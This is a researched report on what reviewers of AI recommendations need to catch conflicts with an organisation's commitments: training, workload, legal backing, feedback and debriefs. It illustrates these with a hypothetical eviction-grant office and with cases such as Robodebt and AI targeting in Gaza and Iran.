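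In the second experiment, 80 trainees had the AI's help on their first 15 scans but not on the next 15. On those later scans they were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for trainees who had never had the AI's help. Such a large gain is surprising because other studies have found that people do worse alone after using AI. He and colleagues cite one in which students got complete solutions to mathematics problems from a chatbot and did worse once they lost access to it. They suggest that their trainees kept learning because they still had to study the scan, which stayed in view, and because the top 3% won a cash prize. They didn't test either explanation, and the experiments were too short to show whether the gain lasts.

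Learning from the same AI can also make people's mistakes more alike. Among trainees who had the AI only in the workshop, a vote of three was right 73.3% of the time, 6.4 points below the 79.7% expected if their mistakes had been unrelated. For trainees who never had the AI, the shortfall was 5.1 points. This small difference makes a second reviewer slightly less useful.

This way of learning could backfire where values are at stake. The trainees learned from an AI that was mostly right about the question they had to answer. A new caseworker who learned from the office's rankings would see hundreds of examples in which steady earners with small debts came first. She might become very good at guessing who will clear their arrears, and come to think that they are the people who deserve a grant. The office should probably teach her its promises before showing her any rankings.

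### Practising on cases with more in them than the score

When a job has no known correct answers to train against, training can aim instead to make people use AI critically. Kawakami and colleagues studied this approach in a randomised online experiment on child-maltreatment screening, published in 2023. Novices practised making decisions with an AI's predictions, at a faster pace than real work allows and with no family at risk. Their patterns of disagreement with the AI became much the same as those of experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that the case narratives had helped them learn when to rely on the predictions.

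It's less clear that novices should learn to decide like experienced workers. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* examines decisions at a child-abuse hotline. Senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to recommend an investigation, even when cases had the same risk score and were otherwise similar. The junior workers' decisions followed the scores more closely. A novice who learned to decide like a senior worker might therefore send investigators to more families. That would protect children if senior workers notice dangers that the score misses, but if they have only become more cautious over the years, it would mean more needless intrusion, which an agency may have promised to avoid.

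The reasons experienced workers give are inconclusive, because anyone can object that a score lacks context. Wildeman also found no principled resistance to such tools among caseworkers, so they were not rejecting the scores on moral grounds.

Experienced workers are still a sensible source of practice cases and of arguments about them. But an organisation that uses their decisions as the correct answers should first check those decisions against its own commitments. Otherwise it may train new reviewers to repeat habits that conflict with those commitments.

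None of the experiments described so far, even the one on child-maltreatment screening, gave trainees an organisation's promises to uphold.

### A training session for the eviction office

The office could combine parts of most of these methods in one afternoon. The senior caseworker would prepare 12 past applications with the names changed and run the real system on them. About half of the recommendations should be sound, so that nobody can do well by overriding everything. The rest should contain different kinds of fault, since practice with one kind may not help with another.

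| Practice file | What the system does | What the caseworker can find out | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother of two with five months' arrears | Recommends refusing her and paying a man who lives alone | Two children live with her | Override |
| Couple with a disabled son | Recommends paying them | The father lost his job last week | Pay them and arrange debt advice |
| Retired man | Recommends refusing him and paying a woman who lives alone | His granddaughter has moved in | Override |
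| Tenant with no payslips | Drops the application before ranking | Bank statements show the tenant's income | Put the application back |
| Mother of one with one month's arrears | Recommends paying her | Nothing that counts against it | Accept |
| Single man with six months' arrears | Recommends refusing him | He has no priority, and other households need the money | Accept |

The session would begin with a short talk about the office's promises and what the score measures. Caseworkers need this information, but nothing in the experiments suggests that a talk would be enough.

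Each caseworker would then work through the files alone, perhaps starting with the mother of two. The caseworker decides whether to accept the refusal and writes down why. The trainer waits until then to point out the two children and the promise to put them first. Next, the caseworker compares the mother's file with two others. The system recommends paying the mother of one, so there is no conflict. The single man also has large arrears, but refusing him breaks no promise. The caseworker then uses all three files to write a rule, perhaps "When the list refuses someone with large arrears, check for children or a disabled member."

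This follows Mozannar and colleagues' four steps, which they tested on factual errors with online workers. Only half of those workers drew the right lessons, so the trainer should read each rule and discuss the bad ones before anyone moves on. That extra step is untested but unlikely to do harm.

The retired man's file looks in order. Before deciding, a caseworker can learn about his granddaughter only by asking to phone him. The trainer then plays the man and answers the caseworker's questions. A caseworker who doesn't ask will refuse him and then hear about the girl. The spacecraft experiments suggest that a mistake like this teaches more than a warning, but that the lesson may be narrow. The set therefore includes the tenant with no payslips, whose application the caseworker can find only by looking beyond the list.

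Some files should have no agreed answer, such as that of the father who says his three children live with him but can't prove it. The trainer shouldn't mark anyone right or wrong on these files. The caseworkers can compare their reasons, and the senior caseworker can explain what the office did at the time and whether it was a good decision. Kawakami and colleagues' experiment gives some support to practising on rich case histories. But it didn't test group discussion, where one confident colleague could easily sway the rest.

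The session would end with four new files and no feedback. The office should count the broken promises that caseworkers catch and the sound recommendations they override, because a session that raised both numbers would only have made people more suspicious. It should repeat the exercise with different files a month later. The students in the spacecraft experiments had to remember their lesson for an afternoon at most, but a caseworker may not meet a family like the retired man's for weeks.

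The riskiest assumption is that training methods tested on catching wrong answers will also help reviewers catch recommendations that break the organisation's promises. The office could get a rough idea by training half of its caseworkers this month and the other half next month, and giving everyone the same new files to review in between.

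## What authority, time and legal backing does a reviewer need?

Suppose the afternoon's training works, and the caseworker now looks for children among the refusals and wants to phone people whose forms may be out of date. She has 240 applications to review in two eight-hour days, or four minutes each. Reading a file takes three minutes and a phone call takes ten. After reading every file, she has four hours left, enough to call 24 households, or one in ten. The retired man's file looks in order, so she will probably refuse him without hearing about his granddaughter.

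She would need a little over four days instead of two to phone all 140 households marked for refusal on the list. She can get the extra days from her manager but not from more training.

There are few experiments on these working conditions. Most of the evidence comes from accounts of systems that went wrong, and these accounts often don't distinguish wrong predictions from broken commitments.

### How can a workplace defeat a good reviewer?

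Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for overseeing a system effectively: causal power (the ability to make a real difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise and reduce a risk), self-control, and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests). A reviewer needs all four, but how much of each depends on the job.

A reviewer with formal authority to override an AI recommendation may not be able to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could officially override the category, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, according to the EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). Where managers had banned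 overrides, advisers couldn't correct a category even when they saw it was unfair.

Speed targets and large caseloads make it harder for reviewers to understand what they are checking, and they probably harm checks against the organisation's commitments more than checks of fact. The EDPS notes that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving can take less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. If a manager sets a quota by timing the easier task, reviewers will have too little time for the harder one.

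Exhaustion and boredom both weaken self-control, and a caseworker on her 230th file may be both tired and bored. Social media moderators often have seconds to judge each distressing post, sometimes without any counselling. At the other extreme, the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car was watching television on her phone when the car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Investigators criticised both her distraction and Uber's failure to ensure that she was supervising the car.

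Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows how targets can affect reviewers' intentions. Software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records, and mismatches often led to debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because management cared more about the number sent than their accuracy. The EDPS concludes that these employees had, in theory, the power and understanding to override the system, but that their targets led them to pursue the wrong aim. The case involved conflicts with fairness and the law as well as factual errors.

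Fear of blame can have a similar effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may accept a recommendation if they doubt they could justify rejecting it. The EDPS adds that reviewers may especially fear that the system will later prove to have been right.

When a recommendation conflicts with the organisation's values, the system's prediction is often still accurate. Most families like the mother of two will still be in arrears six months after a grant, so a manager who judged overrides by whether the debts were cleared would blame the caseworker for keeping the office's promise.

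Some reviewers also have conflicting roles. A hiring manager, for example, may have to prevent unfairness and also invite only the strongest candidates. In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, recruiters and bankers tended to side with the company, which the EDPS takes as a sign that an organisation's culture can undermine oversight. But the same loyalty might help an organisation that makes its commitments explicit, because staff would then see that upholding them is in the organisation's interests, though nobody seems to have tested this.

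*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that designing jobs to be satisfying and motivating could make reviewers more likely to have suitable intentions. A badly designed job can lead some people to reject sound recommendations in order to feel needed.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives practical measures for many of these points. Reviewers should have a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks while reviewing, and rest periods after demanding decisions. Their job description should state that they may override the system. They should also be able to halt the whole system, without reprisal, if they suspect a wider fault. The checklist gives no figure for the maximum workload. The eviction office could work one out by timing careful reviews of its practice files, including the phone calls.

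### Which conflicts can a single reviewer not see?

Even with unlimited time, a caseworker reviews one case at a time. Suppose caseworkers choose 200 times in a year between a household with children and one with a disabled adult for a remaining grant. Both have priority, so each time the caseworker picks the household that a grant seems more likely to keep housed, relying partly on the system's score. Households with children get the grant in 150 of the 200 cases.

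Every note gives a sensible reason, and a senior caseworker who checked any one of them would approve it. But people who are too disabled to work may have less chance of clearing a debt, so the office has in effect put many of them second. The count shows that someone needs to decide whether the score should carry so much weight. It doesn't prove on its own that the office broke its promise, because there may be good reasons for the difference.

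Gaube and colleagues propose three layers of oversight, which would give someone the job of looking for such patterns. Real-time oversight means correcting or stopping individual recommendations before they do harm. Systemic oversight means watching many cases over days or weeks and then changing the system, the task or the organisation. Compliance oversight means enforcing laws and contracts. A hospital compliance officer, for example, might use patients' reports to make the developer retrain a model.

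| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it in the eviction office | Caseworker | Manager and data analyst | Legal officer |
| What they look at | One applicant's file | A year's decisions, and applications dropped before ranking | Complaints, the law and the vendor's contract |
| A conflict they could find | The retired man's granddaughter lives with him | Disabled adults lose most of the close decisions | The pattern amounts to unlawful discrimination |
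| What they can do | Override the recommendation | Change the ranking, the questions or the caseload | Require a change or stop the system |

One person can work in more than one layer. A caseworker who keeps finding families with children among the refusals should override those recommendations and tell the manager. The manager could then have the software put all priority households at the top of the list before ranking them by score. Caseworkers would no longer have to override refusals like the one for the mother of two, and could spend their time on facts the software lacks, such as who has moved in.

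Fixing a system before using it would often be better than relying on overrides. The EDPS advises that organisations should not use a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly until they have fixed the problem.

People in the higher layers need power too. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Disadvantaged students suffered disproportionately. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

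The case for three layers is mostly conceptual. Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. The template can therefore expose gaps on paper, but Gaube and colleagues didn't test whether organisations with three layers catch more errors or conflicts.

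### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act includes duties on reviewers' training and authority, but the most important ones don't apply yet.

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 to organisations that provide AI systems or use them in their work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened it in July 2026 to reduce the burden, particularly on smaller companies. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee any particular level. A general course would probably be enough to comply, but despite their training, the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial still did worse when the AI's advice contained errors.

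Article 14 requires developers to let reviewers understand and override high-risk systems. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must also verify an identification separately before an organisation acts on it, according to the European Commission. Governments can waive this second requirement for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate.

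The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think that it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not mention time or caseload. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time, but the article also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources, so a regulator or court may have to decide.

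The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A European city with an eviction office like this one could therefore have more than three and a half years before it must give its caseworkers the authority that Article 26 requires.

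The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which covers public bodies as well as companies, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can contest it and ask for a human to intervene. An organisation therefore can't avoid these rules by having a caseworker click "accept" on every file. The Act doesn't set a minimum time for a review to count as meaningful.

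The EDPS's 2025 paper says more about working conditions than either law, though it isn't a legal interpretation. It recommends giving reviewers enough time and making sure they don't fear open or hidden consequences for overriding a recommendation. Where a task has no objectively right answer, reviewers should also have criteria for judging whether a decision is good. For the eviction office, those criteria would include its promises.

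None of this backs the office's own promises unless they overlap with legal rights, such as protection from disability discrimination. The office has to back the others itself, by stating in writing that caseworkers may override the system to keep a promise and that nobody will judge such overrides by the arrears figures.

### How do these conditions hold up in military targeting?

Armed forces have strong reasons to act quickly, and mistakes can kill people. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, so the main legal limits come from the law of armed conflict, which requires distinction, proportionality and precaution.

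In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 on Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described spending about 20 seconds on a recommendation before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

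The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't inspect the system or question the officers, so it is hard to know which account is right.

If the officers' account is accurate, these reviewers lacked epistemic access. A reviewer can't tell that the system has marked the wrong man by checking that the target is male, and 20 seconds seems too short to weigh the likely harm to civilians. Whoever accepted an error rate of one in ten had also made the most important decision before any reviewer saw a name.

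There is more public information about the US military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, identifies possible targets and recommends weapons. The US used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) quotes a US Central Command spokesman as saying the technology "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed.

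Nobody seems to have published how long reviewers spent on each target. The closest figure comes from an interview with Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, the Iraq planning would have taken between 52 and 104 hours per target. In Iran, one person working 12 hours a day for 14 days would have had about five minutes per target.

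Sankar was promoting a product and describing planning rather than review, and other people may have checked the targets afterwards. Software can also save a lot of reading. But five minutes leaves little time to look for anything that isn't on the screen.

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that didn't show the school. The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval compound, but a wall had separated them since at least 2016, and the school had its own website. If the findings are right, a factual error led to the breach of a firm commitment to attack only military objectives.

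More than 120 members of Congress asked whether AI had helped to pick the target and whether a human had verified it. On 24 March, Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation. Even if someone did verify the target, they could have checked the coordinates against the same outdated intelligence and found no problem. A reviewer with time to consult other sources might have found the website. Long before the war, someone responsible for the whole database might have noticed that the entry was years out of date.

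Maven also uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times. The drafts could save a careful lawyer time, but they let a reviewer record a reason without having thought of one.

Some problems are visible only across a whole military campaign. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), US forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month but had not achieved a conclusive victory nearly nine months into the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted in the article, thinks leaders confused speed and scale with military success. A reviewer could have judged every target correctly without learning whether the strikes were achieving their purpose.

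The compliance layer also seems weak. Hudson (2026) argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. It is also uncertain whether AI targeting has made civilians safer. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that civilian harm rose when the US introduced AI to its targeting in Somalia, and finds no evidence that the technology reduced it. AI may not have caused the increase, since other things about the campaign may have changed too.

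### Who takes the blame?

Former military officials blamed humans, not AI, for the school strike, and pointed to outdated data that people had supplied to Maven. But "humans" could mean the people who maintained the data, the person who approved the target, or the commanders who set the pace.

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the person likely to take the blame in such cases a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, even with very little control, and this protects the technology's reputation. The EDPS describes a similar habit in aviation, where investigators may blame a crash on "pilot error" and overlook poor training, badly designed controls or pressure from the airline.

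Sterz and colleagues help to explain why this is unfair. On their account, people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. By that standard, a Polish adviser whose manager had banned overrides was not responsible for an unfair category, even if the adviser's name was on the form.

People who lack control also seem to feel less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on overseeing a drone that crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those with one. The experiment involved a technical failure rather than a conflict with values, but a reviewer who feels unable to change a decision probably has less reason to look for either kind of problem.

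An organisation still shouldn't excuse reviewers from all blame. Feeling accountable can make people more attentive, and a caseworker who had a free afternoon but phoned no one deserves criticism. The EDPS recommends that organisations look for the underlying causes of a failure before they blame an individual.

Suppose the retired man appeals, and the office finds that it refused a household with a child. The manager could ask whether the caseworker was free to override the list, whether she had a chance to learn about the granddaughter, and whether she was too tired to think or under pressure to finish. If she had four minutes for each file, much of the responsibility lies with the manager who set her caseload.

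## How can reviewers find out whether their past decisions were right?

The eviction office learned about the retired man's granddaughter only because he appealed. If he had moved out without complaining, the caseworker would still believe she had handled his file correctly, and would probably handle the next similar file the same way.

She gets little other news about her decisions, and it comes late. Six months after a grant, the office checks who has cleared their arrears, but by then she may have reviewed more than a thousand other files. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper on senior managers, suggests that people who face long delays should check their assumptions and the quality of their evidence in the meantime. The office could phone a few households one week after she decides their cases and ask whether their files were up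 to date. It would then hear about the father's lost job within days.

### The missing half of the results

Waiting longer won't reveal every outcome, because the office sees only the result of the option it chose. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees how well someone works only after hiring them, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains. In bail cases, judges' past decisions likewise hide some of the outcomes that risk tools are supposed to predict, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

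In the eviction office, this could make poor advice look excellent. The warehouse worker has a 90% chance of clearing his debt with a grant and, say, a 70% chance without one. The mother of two has a 35% chance with a grant and, say, 5% without. A grant would raise her chance by 30 points and his by only 20, so it would do more good in her household even if the office cared only about debt. But if the office follows the list, it will see how people like him do with a grant and people like her do without one. It will compare 90% with 5% and conclude that the system chose well.

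*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a partial remedy that relies on differences between decision-makers, since one may accept a case that another would refuse. Suppose the office randomly assigns 100 similar families to each of two caseworkers. The first gives grants to 60 families and the second to 40. A year later, 70 of the first caseworker's families are still in their homes, compared with 62 of the second's. The 20 extra grants seem to have kept eight more families housed.

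With so few families, chance could easily produce a gap of eight, so a real office would need far more families. The comparison also assumes that the caseworkers differ only in whom they pay, and that the office can trace the families it refused. The office could get a more reliable answer by drawing lots between households that its caseworkers can't choose between, then following up both groups.

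Even perfect records wouldn't show whether the office was right to put children first. If the caseworker counted every household still in arrears as a mistake, she would gradually learn to break that promise. She can find out later whether she applied it properly, for example by checking whether the two children really lived in the household. The office has to decide whether the promise itself is a good one.

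### Does it help to learn the right answers?

Participants in experiments on AI advice rarely learn how they did. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only 10 gave any participants feedback on outcomes. With feedback, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, while without it they tended to do slightly worse. The difference was uncertain and could reflect other differences between the studies.

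None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) did so with 420 students, who answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. About half of the students then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, the adviser always argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure about.

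| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Gave up their right answer, with feedback | Gave up their right answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The adviser's record made no significant difference when students received no feedback. Those who did receive feedback learned to resist an adviser that had always been wrong, but they also learned to trust one that had always been right, and two-thirds of them followed it when it made its first mistake. Honest feedback about an accurate system's record could therefore make an organisation's reviewers less likely to catch the system's rare errors.

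It could also weaken checks on commitments. Caseworkers who are told, correctly, that the list predicts debt very accurately might stop looking for children among the refusals. This is a guess, because the students answered only factual questions.

What people say about a system can also be a poor guide to how they use it. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues that gave no feedback, students rated the adviser that was always wrong as less accurate than the one that was always right, but they still adopted each adviser's answer about 90% of the time on the final question. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) likewise warns that feedback may change people's stated beliefs about an AI without changing how much they rely on it. An office that wants to know whether feedback has worked should therefore look at its caseworkers' decisions.

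People can learn counterintuitive patterns in some conditions. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used an AI's stated confidence to predict whether it was correct. They improved with practice even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. However, each prediction was clearly right or wrong, and participants had only one signal to learn about.

### Doctors who saw their patients recover

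Doctors often see whether their patients recover. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether seeing these outcomes is enough to expose a faulty AI system. They ran two online experiments in which each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. The doctors read that an AI had classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

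The classification was meaningless, because both groups had the same chance of recovering. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well for both, and in the second it did nothing for either. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
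|---|---|---|
| Doctors, after exclusions | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating, both groups | 50 | 0 |
| Doctors' average rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Doctors' average rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

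In both experiments, the doctors gave the drug more often to patients with the "high sensitivity" label and thought it worked better for them. In the second, they also believed that a useless drug worked. The doctors had more than ten years' experience on average. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked about attitudes to AI, which made no detectable difference to how often doctors gave the drug.

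The doctors' choices may explain part of the first result. At their average treatment rates, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients and about 48% of the others would recover, only because the others got the drug less often. A doctor who counted recoveries without checking who had received the drug would think the AI was right. The caseworker would make the same mistake if she compared the warehouse worker's 90% with the mother's 5%.

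This can't explain the second experiment, where 70% of both groups recovered with or without the drug. On average, the doctors gave the drug to about 11 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients and withheld it from 19, so they could have noticed that untreated patients recovered just as often. Perhaps they rated how often treated patients recovered and forgot to subtract those who would have recovered anyway. That would fit the ratings near 70, but not the lower ratings for the other group.

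Vinas and colleagues point out that the doctors may have been partly reasonable to follow the label, because they knew nothing else about the patients, the disease or how the AI worked, and medical training teaches doctors to respect established classifications. In practice, a doctor would also have the patient's history. The researchers asked participants twice whether they were doctors, but relied on their word.

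The experiments tested a factual error, but the first one also shows how such an error could lead to unfair treatment. A hospital that had promised equal treatment would give one group a useful drug less often because of a worthless label, and its doctors would think their experience supported this.

These doctors also had much better feedback than the caseworker will get. They immediately learned the outcome for every patient, including those they chose not to treat. If people can miss a pattern under those conditions, an organisation shouldn't expect reviewers to find one from memory. Someone should count the results for them and show treated and untreated cases separately. Vinas and colleagues didn't test whether such a summary would have helped.

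### Tutors who couldn't see what their corrections did

Few studies have followed reviewers through months of real work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises. The tutors read some of the conversations afterwards, too late to stop a bad answer from reaching a student, and commented on how the assistant should have behaved.

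The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that it made any difference. One said they "don't know whether it helps". The tutors had some reason for doubt, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their comments before using them to change the assistant, and used them only once.

That change came in the ninth week, when the researchers rewrote the assistant's instructions to include the tutors' recurring complaints. They also gave the tutors a new interface where they could filter conversations (by length, for example), save them for later and share interesting ones with each other. Tutors could also use it to message students and receive comments on their own feedback.

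The tutors liked the filter because it let them choose where to spend their effort, and one said that sharing created "a sense of community". But in the questionnaire, all but one rated the work as only as sociable as before or less so, perhaps because sharing made them notice how little contact they had. Most felt more capable after the changes, but they still doubted whether their corrections mattered.

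Some of the tutors' difficulty concerned values, because nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave, such as how much help it should give before a student had tried the exercise. One tutor realised that they had called something a problem in one conversation but not in another. Others asked for a common standard to make the result fair. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show people where they disagree, but that someone responsible for the system has to choose the standard.

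Eight tutors are too few for firm conclusions, and they used the new interface for only about three weeks. All the changes were introduced together, and there was no comparison group. The study measured how the tutors felt about the work, not whether they became better at spotting bad answers. The stakes were also much lower than in the eviction office. A caseworker who thinks a family may lose its home might stay motivated for longer, or might find it harder to bear not knowing what happened.

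### Debriefs and case conferences

In a debrief, people talk through a recent event to learn from it. According to *Enhancing your practice*, the US Army developed its version, the after-action review, in the 1970s. Senior officers had previously lectured soldiers on their mistakes, which seemed to harm performance. In an after-action review, a leader asks open questions and the soldiers assess their own work.

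The evidence for debriefs comes from work without AI. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined results from 46 groups of participants and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25%. This means that an average performer would move from the middle of the ranking to about 75th place in 100, counting from the bottom, not that people made 25% fewer mistakes. Without three unusually large results, the gain was 21%. The average debrief lasted about 18 minutes, which is short for a gain of this size.

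*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies and found a somewhat larger average effect. But only six of Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 46 groups were doing real work; the rest were in simulations. *After-Action Reviews* (2021), QIC-WD's summary for US child-welfare agencies, reports that most of the rigorous studies are still of training. A simulation usually has a known right answer, so these results may not apply to a caseworker who never learns how a refusal turned out.

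Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted something as a debrief only if people took an active part, discussed a specific event, drew on more than one source of information and aimed to learn without punishing anyone. Keeping a diary or listening to a coach's advice didn't count. A manager who told the caseworker what she had done wrong with the retired man's file would therefore be giving her feedback but not a debrief.

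*Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* lists four questions that many debriefs use: what was supposed to happen, what happened, why the two differed, and what people can learn. In the retired man's case, the office was supposed to give priority to a household with a child, but it refused him because the form was out of date and the caseworker had no time to phone. The office might text every applicant before the review to ask who lives with them now. This would take much less time than 140 phone calls.

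Hospitals hold a similar meeting, usually called a morbidity and mortality conference, in which doctors present the case of a patient who died or suffered a complication and discuss the care with colleagues. Everyone may know how the case ended, which can make a sensible decision look careless. The presenter could reduce this problem by pausing just before the decision and asking the others what they would do. The presenter could also withhold the AI's recommendation until they have answered.

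Such meetings may suit value judgements better than factual ones, because colleagues can compare reasons even when no outcome will settle the matter. In the eviction office, they could discuss the father who couldn't prove that his children lived with him, and agree how to treat similar cases. This would give caseworkers the common standard that the tutors asked for. But no one has tested whether case conferences make people better at checking AI recommendations.

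Debriefs and conferences also tend to start with something that has visibly gone wrong. If the office discussed only appeals, it would miss the people who were wrongly refused and did not appeal, so it should discuss some randomly chosen files too.

### Deciding a sample of cases again

For those files, the office could have a panel make the decision again. Each month, three caseworkers might take 20 old applications, most of them refused, with the system's ranking and the original decision removed. Each would decide alone, and then they would compare answers.

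If all three panel members would pay a family that the office refused, the first caseworker probably missed something, and they can show her what it was. If the panel splits, the office's rules may be at fault, and the senior caseworker should clarify them before anyone blames the first caseworker. She gets an answer about both the promise and the prediction within weeks.

A panel can also be wrong. Three people from the same office may all overlook tenants who never finished an application, or share a low opinion of people with large debts. Someone from a tenants' organisation might notice what they miss. If the panel sees only the paperwork, it will refuse the retired man again, so its members need time to make phone calls.

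There is little direct evidence for such panels in AI-assisted work. The closest comparison is probably with experts who check each other's medical reports on whether people are fit to work. *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training* evaluated a course for these experts, but the two groups it compared judged different reports, so differences in how much the experts within each group agreed could have come from the reports or the training. The office can avoid this problem by giving every panel member the same files.

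An organisation could use panels or planted cases to measure how often its reviewers make mistakes. A panel meant for teaching needs fewer files and a longer discussion of each.

### Telling reviewers what their overrides changed

The tutors' doubts suggest another remedy, which is to tell reviewers the results of their decisions. The caseworker might get a monthly note: "You overrode 14 recommendations in March. In nine of them, you found a child who wasn't on the form. The senior caseworker reversed one override. Because of those nine cases, we now text every applicant to ask who lives with them."

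There is little evidence that this would help. The tutors valued the comments on their own feedback and wanted them more often, and they expected the work to feel more worthwhile if the assistant kept changing in response. But these opinions don't show that such notes improve decisions.

The note should leave out which of her households are still in arrears, because the office needs those figures to judge its grants rather than its caseworkers.

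But it should cover recommendations she accepted and someone later overturned, such as the retired man's refusal. If she hears only about her overrides, she won't learn which other recommendations she should have overridden.

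## Does the ability to check last through months and years of use?

Suppose the caseworker's note for next March records four overridden recommendations, down from 14 this March. Her manager might conclude that she has stopped checking, or that she and the system now work well together. Four different changes could explain the drop.

A person may correct fewer of an AI system's recommendations after months of use for several reasons. She may have lost the skill to recognise a conflict with her organisation's mission or ethics. She may still be able to find conflicts but have grown complacent and stopped looking. She may have learned where the system is reliable, so that she trusts it with better reason and leaves sound recommendations alone. Or the system may have changed and now make fewer recommendations that conflict with the organisation's mission or ethics.

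The office could start to tell these explanations apart by giving her two sets of last year's files that she hasn't seen. She would review one set without the list and the other with the recommendations the system made at the time.

| What changed | Files without the list | Files with last year's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | She makes more mistakes than a year ago | She misses conflicts she would once have caught |
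| Complacency | She does as well as before | She misses conflicts she would once have caught |
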